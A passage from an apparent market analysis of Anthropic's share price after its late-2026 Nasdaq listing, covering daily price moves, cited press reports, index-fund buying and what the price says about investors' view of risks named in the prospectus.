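| November 20 | $88.30 | –9% | The S&P 500 and Dow indexes fell into a correction |
| November 24 | $81.91 | About –6% | No clear cause |
| November 27 | About $92 | +11% | The Nasdaq Composite rose 2.3% |
| November 30 | $106.45 | +16% | The index provider MSCI added Anthropic at the close; Amodei published his essay |
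| December 3 | About $121 | +8.3% | The main US indexes closed mixed |

Venema (2026) reports in *Nasdaq Dives 1,261 Points as Anthropic, AI Stocks Sink* that the Nasdaq was already in a correction, a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak. Investors were worried about the removal of Nvidia's chief executive and about new data centers becoming harder to approve after the Democrats' election victory. Bloomberg also connected the fall in Anthropic's shares to Apple's plans for its own AI agent.

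Anthropic's shares fell as low as $75.61 on November 24 before recovering to $81.91, according to *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026). Peter Andersen of Andersen Capital Management told Reuters that, like most IPOs, this one had probably been overpriced, and that this was "the real price discovery". Facebook's shares also fell below their offering price on their second day of trading in 2012.

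His verdict soon looked premature because the shares rebounded, as AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) describes. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026) reports another record close on December 3. During that session, ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put the valuation at nearly $2.2 trillion, or about 27 times October's run rate. Five analysts who recommended buying the shares on the first day had an average target of about $116, according to Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026), and the shares had passed that too.

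Part of the rise probably came from index funds, which must buy a company's shares when it joins the index they track, regardless of its prospects. The research firm Intropic estimated that such funds could buy up to 30% of the shares on offer, and the biggest daily gain came on the day MSCI added Anthropic. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German market report, predicts that Anthropic's coming entry into the Nasdaq 100 will add more demand. But index funds can't explain the whole rise, because traders knew MSCI's date in advance and the shares kept climbing after it.

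### What the price reveals about the August concerns

IPO buyers had the prospectus, with its warnings about computing costs, China, the government and catastrophic accidents, and still paid more than the company first asked. The August concerns together were not enough to put off the buyers Anthropic needed, though those buyers may still have thought the concerns were serious.

Suppose one investor thinks Anthropic will be worth $2 trillion if all goes well, but sees a one in four chance that it will end up worth nothing. Another sees no such danger but expects slower growth and values the company at $1.5 trillion. Both would pay $83 a share, so the price doesn't show which concern worries investors most.

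The $500 billion gap between August's $2 trillion and November's $1.5 trillion also doesn't measure the effect of investors' concerns. The higher figure was a hope among existing owners. After August, growth slowed and AI shares fell, and banks usually set an IPO price below the level at which they expect the shares to trade.

The rebound is a stronger reason for caution. Anthropic's valuation rose by about $700 billion in six trading days between November 24 and December 3. The company published no new quarterly accounts in that time, and no court or legislature removed any of the main risks. So few shares are available that changes in market mood and index fund purchases can move the price a lot.

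Single events can be more informative if the shares move much more than the market within hours of news about one concern. November 30 is not such a case, because Amodei's essay and the MSCI purchases fell on the same day. A decision by the D.C. Circuit on whether to rehear the Pentagon case would be easier to interpret. Once OpenAI lists, which is expected in 2027, its shares can be compared with Anthropic's. A fall in both would point to worries about AI in general, while a fall in Anthropic's alone would point to a concern specific to Anthropic.
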